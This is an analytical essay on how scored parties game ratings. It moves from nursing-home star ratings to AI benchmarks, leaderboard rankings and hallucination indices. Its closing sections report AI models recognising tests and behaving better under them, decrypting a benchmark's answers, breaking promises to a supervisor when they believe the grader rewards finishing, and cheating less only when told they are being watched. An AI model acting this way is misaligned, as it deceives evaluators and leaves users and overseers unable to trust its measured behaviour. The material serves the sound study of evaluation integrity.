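The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched the website Nursing Home Compare in 1998. It published more and more data about each home, but according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, the data did not seem to influence admissions in the early years. At a congressional hearing in 2007, Senator Ron Wyden complained that families could compare washing machines more easily than nursing homes. The next year, CMS converted the data into star ratings.

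Each home gets one to five stars for health inspections, for staffing, and for quality measures based on assessments of its residents. Government inspectors inspect the homes, but the homes originally reported the data for the other two ratings themselves. The overall rating starts from the inspection stars. A home can gain a star for high staffing and another for high quality measures, and can lose a star for a very low score on either. A home with three inspection stars can therefore reach five overall without doing any better at inspections.

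The star ratings affected admissions and were linked to profits. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) cites a study in which one-star nursing homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6%. In the paper's own data on 1,219 Californian homes, three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day and five-star homes made $16.88.

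Between 2009 and 2013, the self-reported ratings rose and the inspection ratings did not:

| | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five stars for quality measures | about 40% | 60% |
| One star for quality measures | about 20% | under 10% |
| Four or five stars overall | 35% | 55% |
| Inspection stars | | no change |

The flat inspection results are weaker evidence of inflation than they look, because CMS awards inspection stars largely on a curve within each state. Even if every home had improved, the share with four or five inspection stars would have stayed about the same.

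Comparisons between homes are more informative. In any given year, a home's inspection stars had a correlation of only about 0.2 with each of its self-reported ratings. Its self-reported ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with its inspection result the following year, although real improvements should have helped at the next inspection. Han and colleagues also counted the complaints that California's health department received about each home:

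| Inspection stars | Overall stars | Average number of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 |

Five-star homes that had started from three inspection stars drew far more complaints than other five-star homes, which a family choosing among them would have wanted to know. Among homes with three inspection stars, extra self-reported stars made little difference to complaints.

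The self-reported figures still contained some information. Homes that averaged 1.5 stars or less on these figures had about 6.1 complaints, compared with 3.1 for homes with five stars. Among homes with four inspection stars, those that gained a fifth had significantly fewer complaints than the rest. The study uses the number of complaints rather than the rate per resident, which makes large homes look worse.

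Han and colleagues then estimated how many homes had inflated their figures. They fitted a model to homes that showed no sign of inflation and flagged any other home whose overall rating was higher than the model could explain. This identified 6% of the suspect records, or 12.5% with a looser threshold. The method catches only blatant cases, and these are too few to explain a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of highly rated homes. The rest could be real improvement, modest exaggeration or both.

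In 2014 the *New York Times* reported that nearly two-thirds of 50 homes on a federal watch list had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures. The Center for Medicare Advocacy repeated the check in 2016 with 42 homes from the list. Nearly all had one star for inspections, but self-reported figures had lifted 19 of them to two stars overall. The Center regards this as manipulation. But CMS puts homes on the list because of bad inspections, so their other ratings would tend to be better than their inspection ratings even if every home were honest. A home in trouble may also hire more staff.

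### What payroll records changed

Before CMS used payroll records, two weeks of staffing determined a nursing home's rating for the year. The John A. Hartford Foundation's *Public reporting alone will not fix nursing home problems* describes how a home could hire extra staff for those two weeks and let them go right after. *The Relationship Between Reported Staffing and Expenditures in Nursing Homes* finds that after the star system began, the number of licensed practical nurses that homes reported was less closely related to their spending. We would expect this if some homes had improved their figures without paying for more nurses.

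The Affordable Care Act required nursing homes to submit auditable payroll data. CMS began collecting the data in 2016 and using it in the ratings in April 2018, according to VUMC's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt compared the payroll data with the staffing claims of 15,399 homes. McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports that 70% of homes had claimed more staff than their payroll showed. Some of those claims may have been accurate for a fortnight when staffing was unusually high.

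CMS cut the staffing ratings of 1 in 11 nursing homes, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Medicare slashes star ratings for staffing at 1 in 11 nursing homes*. HealthDay's *Updated staffing data lowers ratings for many nursing homes* (2018) reports that homes received one star for staffing because they had no registered nurse on many days, submitted payroll data that CMS could not verify, or submitted none. Some homes may therefore have lost stars for poor records rather than a proven shortage of nurses.

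Payroll records made the staffing figures harder to fake, but homes could still look better than they were. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, pointed out that the stars were based on quarterly averages, which hide days with few staff. *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* simulates adding a measure of day-to-day variation and finds that it would change the staffing rating of 21% of homes. A *New York Times* investigation, summarized in Advisory Board's *CMS' nursing home ratings offer 'a badly distorted picture' of care* (2021), found that administrators' hours counted as staffing. Critics cited in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* also object that homes can predict inspections, which take place every 9 to 15 months, and fix problems in advance.

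The inspections were a good second index, but they did little to restrain gaming of the self-reported ones. A home that exaggerated its staffing did not get a worse inspection result, and the formula for the overall rating gave it an extra star. Payroll data worked better because it measured staffing too, using records that were harder to alter.

### Metrics that move separately and metrics that move together

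AI developers can also raise one index without affecting another, even if they report everything honestly. Corso (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, describes a study of more than 500 image-recognition models, which he carried out with colleagues at Stanford. The models identified wild animals, detected cancer in medical images or classified land use from satellite photographs. The researchers measured five aspects of reliability:

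- accuracy on images like those in the training data
- accuracy on slightly different images, such as scans from another hospital
- the ability to recognise images unlike anything in the training data
- how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy
- resistance to images that someone had altered to fool it

Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five metrics, which had little correlation with one another. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University that funded the study, concludes that developers could combine several changes that each improve one metric without damaging the others. But it also concludes that qualities nobody measures, including performance in real use, may not improve at all.

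Two methods were exceptions and improved performance on every metric: fine-tuning a large pretrained model instead of training a new one, and combining several different models into an ensemble. CSET reports that pretraining slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images, although Corso reports that the best fine-tuned models improved on all five metrics in the animal task.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models only classified images, and pretraining has since become standard for leading AI systems. Nobody was competing for a place in a ranking, so the study shows how metrics are related but not how developers respond to them.

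More recent evidence suggests that metrics can conflict. Stanford HAI's 2026 report describes an experiment on four sets of facial images in which adding noise during training improved privacy but lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. In a comparison of 11 language models, GPT-4 scored highest on accuracy and robustness, while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. These studies cover narrow tasks or old models. When two metrics conflict, publishing only one encourages developers to sacrifice the other, while publishing both at least lets readers see the tradeoff.

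Tests of general capability overlap much more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyzes the results of 16 AI systems on more than 50 benchmarks and finds that one common factor accounts for 67% of the variation between benchmarks. Adding another capability test would therefore often do little to help a buyer identify the better system. It could still help catch gaming, because if two tests normally give similar results, a system that does very well on one and badly on the other is worth investigating.

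### Small models with low hallucination rates

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's current AA-Omniscience leaderboard, at 8%. As its name suggests, the model has only about 1.7 billion parameters. The 8% rate means that it abstained or gave a partial answer on 92% of the questions it did not get fully right, but very different systems can have the same rate.

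The four invented systems below all have a hallucination rate of 8%. If they had to answer every question, the two weak ones would get 5% right and the two strong ones 70%. The careful systems never abstain on a question they would have answered correctly, while the others abstain at random.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, abstains at random | 0.4% | 8.0% | 91.6% | −8 |
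| Weak and careful | 5.0% | 7.6% | 87.4% | −3 |
| Strong, abstains at random | 15.7% | 6.7% | 77.5% | 9 |
| Strong and careful | 70.0% | 2.4% | 27.6% | 68 |

Only the last system would be much use to someone with questions like these. The first cannot distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, yet its hallucination rate is as good as that of the others. Readers therefore need to know the accuracy and the share of questions attempted to judge whether a low rate is impressive.

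The table also suggests why very small models rank near the top. A system that knows few of the answers loses little accuracy by abstaining. Random abstention lowers the weak system's accuracy by fewer than 5 points and the strong system's by 54. Using accuracy as the second index therefore gives developers of strong systems far more reason to avoid excessive abstention than developers of weak ones.

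### Why diverse benchmarks give unstable rankings

If a publisher merges several indices into one ranking, it runs into a problem from the theory of voting. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task in a benchmark as a voter and each AI model as a candidate. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

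- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the final ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two, not on who else is running.
- The method produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' preferences are.

Many benchmarks break the third condition. Some rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats another model on a task. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which a model D joins three existing ones:

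| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B tie with 10 wins each. D is then added, and it loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three, so B has 19 wins and A has 16. (The paper prints 17 for A, which does not change the order.) B takes the lead although the order of A and B has not changed on any task. A company that owned B could therefore gain by submitting D, an inferior model.

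Arrow's theorem does not cover benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested those by experiment. They replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This pulls all models' scores on the task closer together without changing their order, which reduces the task's influence on the average. They then used an algorithm to search for the combination of these changes that would disturb the ranking most.

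The more model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change. This correlation was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The algorithm could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, but only 11% on GLUE, a set of similar language tasks.

Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant, but the algorithm could randomize about 99% of a task's answers, which almost removes the task. A milder version that had to keep at least half of each task's answers still reversed 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The experiment suggests that when tasks disagree, the ranking depends heavily on each task's weight. This is a problem for a composite index, but not for a publisher that reports its indices separately.

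### Whether later work removes the problem

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) replies that Arrow's fourth condition asks for too much. A ranking method has to handle only the patterns that real metrics produce, and these are more orderly than arbitrary votes. For example, when models are ordered by size, each metric's scores may peak at one size and fall as models get larger or smaller. If an odd number of metrics fit such a pattern, ranking one model above another whenever it scores higher on most metrics always gives a consistent result.

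They tested this on 57 subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random votes. But the result depended on which three metrics voted:

| Metrics | Consistent rankings |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

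The failures are cycles. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three metrics.

This partly answers Zhang and Hardt. Stable rankings are often possible, but they are easiest to get when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, and then the extra metrics add little. Most of the comparisons also involved only a few models, and the conditions held less often when there were more. For the remaining cases, *Beyond Arrow* sensibly suggests publishing a shortlist of models that beat all the others instead of forcing a ranking.

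Some disagreement between tests may also come from uneven preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings agreed much more closely after every model had received the same kind of practice on the test. A benchmark can therefore look diverse partly because developers have prepared for different parts of it.

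The way a publisher combines tasks also affects how many of them a developer must game. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a model would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task gives it a perfect score there and changes nothing else. The figures are for the median model:

| How the benchmark combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
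|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Adding tasks gives a benchmark only limited protection against gaming if it averages their scores. A typical model could top MMLU by memorizing 28% of the subjects, and strong models need even fewer. With average scores, 14% of the models could have reached first place by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% under win rates.

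Win rates were the hardest to rig in this way, but they are also the method under which B overtook A when D joined. A publisher that uses them would need to limit how many models each company can enter.

### Cost, advertising and the headline number

Running more tests costs more, and *BenTo*, a paper on reducing the number of tasks in benchmarks, describes the expense as a severe burden on the development of language models. Accuracy and hallucination rate come from the same answers, so reporting both requires no extra tests. An index with its own questions and graders does add expense, but it is also the kind most likely to catch a leak or a grading error. A publisher can save money by using fewer tasks, though the smaller set may not reproduce the full ranking. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, a few well-chosen tasks reproduced it almost perfectly for one benchmark (a correlation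 of 0.99) and less well for another (0.75). The researchers chose those tasks after seeing all the results, so a publisher choosing in advance would probably do worse.

More indices also give developers more chances to find one on which they rank well. Suppose ten companies have equally good systems, and the leader on each index is random. With one index, a company has a 10% chance of leading. With five unrelated indices, it has a 41% chance of leading at least one, and it can advertise only those it leads.

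There is little direct evidence on how often companies advertise selectively. Stanford HAI finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests such as MMLU and SWE-bench, but few report results on responsible AI tests, such as those for safety and fairness. This is consistent with selective advertising, although developers may also think that customers care more about capability. A publisher can't control advertisements, but it can display all its indices together, so that anyone who looks up the advertised one sees the others.

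The most serious objection to additional indices is that they are often combined into one. Even the researchers who found that reliability had five largely separate parts combined them into a weighted average, which they called a holistic reliability score. Nursing Home Compare suggests why publishers do this. Ten years of detailed data had little visible effect on admissions, but the overall star rating did affect them. According to research cited by the Center for Medicare Advocacy, though, families responded only to one-star and five-star ratings. If buyers of AI systems behave the same way, developers will care mainly about the headline number, and a separate index will restrain them only if it affects that number or if large customers check it themselves.

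### When an added index helps, and how to test it

In these cases, an added index was most useful when it checked the same quality from a source that was harder to manipulate, as payroll records did for staffing. It was much less useful when a trick could raise one score without changing the other, as with inspections and self-reported staffing. The scored party must also have points to lose on the second index, and a model that knows few answers does not. The formula for the headline number must also not let a high score on the easier index offset a poor score on the harder one.

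None of this evidence comes from AI developers who faced different sets of indices under otherwise equal conditions. A trial could provide it:

1. Give 40 teams the same open model, the same computing budget and a prize that depends on their published results.
2. Assign ten teams at random to each of four scoring systems: accuracy alone, accuracy and hallucination rate shown separately, the same two merged into a composite, and accuracy plus a second accuracy index with private questions and a different grader.
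3. Afterward, test every model on new questions that no team knew about, and on a useful skill that none of the indices covered, such as correcting an earlier mistake in a long conversation.

If teams' accuracy on the new questions had a standard deviation of 2 points, groups of ten would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 2.5 points.

If the separate hallucination rate restrains guessing, the teams that faced it should give fewer wrong answers to the new questions than the teams scored on accuracy alone, without losing many correct ones. If it only adds a target, their published scores should improve while their results on the new questions do not, or while the uncovered skill gets worse. If only the composite did poorly, the likely cause would be the merging of the scores. If only the private index made a difference, publishers would do better to pay for one independent check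 than to calculate more scores from the same answers.

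## Do AI systems answer differently when they can tell they are being scored?

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The software monitored steering, speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the standard laboratory test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

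The laboratory's measurements were accurate, but only for how the cars behaved there. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. The European Union, which had already been developing a road test, made one compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt and partly because portable instruments are less precise.

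An AI system that recognized a test and became more careful would mislead the readers of an accuracy index in the same way. Keeping the questions private would not prevent this, because the system could recognize that it was being tested without having seen the questions before. A second index would not help either if its questions also looked like a test. The two indices would agree, and readers might take their agreement as confirmation.

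An AI system could learn to behave differently on tests as a side effect of training, without its developer intending it or even knowing. This is an important difference from the Volkswagen case, in which engineers designed the deception, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who approved it.

### Which scores could change

Being tested can't give an AI system facts it doesn't know, whereas a car with working pollution controls can run cleanly whenever its software allows. The AI system can more easily change how willing it is to guess. Suppose it is sure of 60 answers out of 100, all of them correct, and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the other 40.

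| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under test, it answers only when sure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 60 |
| In ordinary use, it answers everything | 68 | 32 | 0 | 100% | 36 |

Accuracy is slightly higher in ordinary use, but nearly a third of the answers are wrong, and the test would have shown no wrong answers. The measures of caution are therefore more vulnerable to this problem than accuracy is.

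Accuracy scores are at risk when a system has tools, because it may use them to get the test's answers. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers. AA-Omniscience gives systems no tools, so they can't get its answers this way.

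A system may answer differently in a test than in use because the instructions differ, which is not necessarily gaming. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and a customer can give the same instruction. The concern is any difference that remains when the instructions are the same.

### Models that follow the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether training makes models answer differently when they can tell they are being scored. They call a model reward-seeking if it has some representation of its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is different from exploiting a flawed test. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) describes a model that could rig its code to pass some checks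 but doesn't because it expects a grader to notice. The model behaves exactly as the developer intended, so its test result looks fine.

A model that follows its grader and one that follows its users behave the same when the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy adopts the style it learned to associate with the grader, the model is following the grader rather than users.

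Stating the grader's and user's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so when a prompt described a conflict between the two, and it submitted the code that the user would prefer.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They first tested trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

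They then tested a choice that matters more, whether the model would keep a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a coding task it could not complete without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

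| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The 9% is more striking than the 87%, because the late version was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents. An evaluator whose grading obviously rewarded honesty might see a model that almost always kept its word, even though the same model broke most of its promises when it believed something different about the grader.

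The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. After Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, the model's average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results come from unfinished, unreleased versions of o3, and from coding tasks rather than factual questions. The effect may also not generalize to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Training of this kind evidently does not always make a model reward-seeking.

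### Why varied training could matter

The variety of training tasks may be part of the answer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

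An example with made-up numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed through a narrow habit that suits one kind of task, or through the general habit of working out what the grader wants. The general habit starts out a thousand times weaker than a narrow one, and each attempt strengthens a narrow habit by 0.2% and the general habit by 0.1%.

- If all 10,000 attempts are at one kind of task, the narrow habit grows about 480 million-fold and the general habit only 22,000-fold. The narrow habit stays far ahead.
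- If the attempts are spread over 100 kinds of task, each narrow habit gets only 100 attempts and grows by 22%. The general habit still grows 22,000-fold and ends up about 18 times as strong as any narrow one.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, behaves similarly: even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety in training can make it dominate.

Like seeking reward, doing what the user intended works across many tasks, if the graders reward it. A variety of tasks should therefore favor both strategies. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where a grader's judgment differs from what users want, so the quality of the graders matters as well as the number of tasks.

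If the prediction is right, publishing more indices could inadvertently encourage reward-seeking, because a developer that trained its system to do well on all of them would be training it on a wider variety of tests.

### Test recognition in current models

Leading models have recognized tests for some time. Fortune (October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant awareness of evaluation and significant reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words.

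*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. If a model suspects a test, the results show how it behaves when suspicious, and an ordinary customer's request may not arouse the same suspicion. This matters for AA-Omniscience because Fable 5.2, which leads the ranking, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

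Anthropic also looked for suspicion that the model did not voice, using tools that read a model's internal activity to review transcripts from its automated tests of behavior. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

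In one small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) put models in a situation where they could cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the added line, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

peralice also ran a broader benchmark of cheating, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. A ranking based on those figures would make Fable 5.2 look much more honest. Yet after reading the transcripts and trying a task from another benchmark, peralice thought that the two models lied and exploited weak graders about equally often. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is an example of how test recognition could change a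 ranking.

### What this means for factual questions

None of these experiments compared how often a model answered factual questions wrongly, or abstained, with and without signs of a test. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did markedly better on hallucination tests and voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often. The two changes may be unrelated, but finding out would require such a comparison.

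An AI system that recognized a test might abstain more because it expected a penalty for errors. But most benchmarks reward guessing, so a system that had learned from them might guess more during a test than in ordinary use, and an index would then make it look worse than it is.

A publisher could test this by asking each question in two forms, once as a bare exam question and once as a realistic message, perhaps from a purchasing manager who is comparing fuels and needs the heating value of coal coke. Each form would appear with and without a statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If systems abstained more on the exam questions even when the statement was the same, they would probably be reacting to the test. With 3,000 questions in each condition and wrong answers to about 12% of them, a difference of 3 percentage points would be very unlikely to arise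 by chance.

A model might still suspect that the realistic messages are a test, so it would help to manipulate that suspicion directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on AI evaluation, describes an experiment on covert behavior, meaning rule-breaking that a model hides. Covert behavior increased when researchers removed reasoning about tests from a model's written reasoning and decreased when they inserted it. The same technique could show whether thinking about a test makes a model abstain.

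Open rubrics make the problem harder to avoid, because a question that mentions points is obviously part of a test. The risk is greatest for general chatbots, whose users almost never mention scoring.

A partial solution would be to describe the stakes in ordinary terms. The purchasing manager could add that a wrong figure would ruin a contract and that "I don't know" is fine. This conveys that errors are serious without announcing a test. However, it is less exact than a stated penalty, and two systems might interpret it differently.

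### Scoring answers from ordinary use

The closest equivalent of a road test would be to grade a random sample of the answers a system has given to real users. The system could not behave differently for the test, because the graders would choose the sample only after the system had answered.

Privacy is an obstacle. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and most have not agreed to let an outside publisher read those conversations. Removing names is not always enough, since the details of a legal dispute, for example, can identify someone. The publisher would also need some assurance that the sample was random, because the developer holds the records.

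Establishing the right answers also takes a lot of work. A fixed test can use one set of reference answers for every system, but in ordinary use each system receives different questions, many of which have no single correct answer. If an expert needed 15 minutes to check each response, checking 3,000 responses per system would take 750 hours for one system and 15,000 for twenty.

Systems are also hard to compare when their users ask questions of different difficulty. Suppose system A gets 5% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones wrong, while system B does better on both, with 4% and 25%. If 70% of A's questions are easy but only 30% of B's are, A will get 12.5% of its questions wrong and B 18.7%. B looks worse because its users ask harder questions. A publisher would have to adjust for difficulty, as New York and Pennsylvania adjusted surgeons' death rates for how ill the patients were,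 and the adjustment could miss something important.

Some of these problems would be smaller if volunteers agreed to share their conversations. The publisher could then send the same real questions to every system through ordinary accounts. This would reduce the privacy problem and let the publisher reuse the reference answers. But volunteers may not ask typical questions, and they may leave out the most sensitive ones.

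The sample could be fairly small if it were used only to check an index. If 12% of 500 graded answers were wrong, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points. A sample of that size would be too imprecise to rank the leading systems, but it would easily reveal a system that gave almost no wrong answers under test and many in ordinary use.
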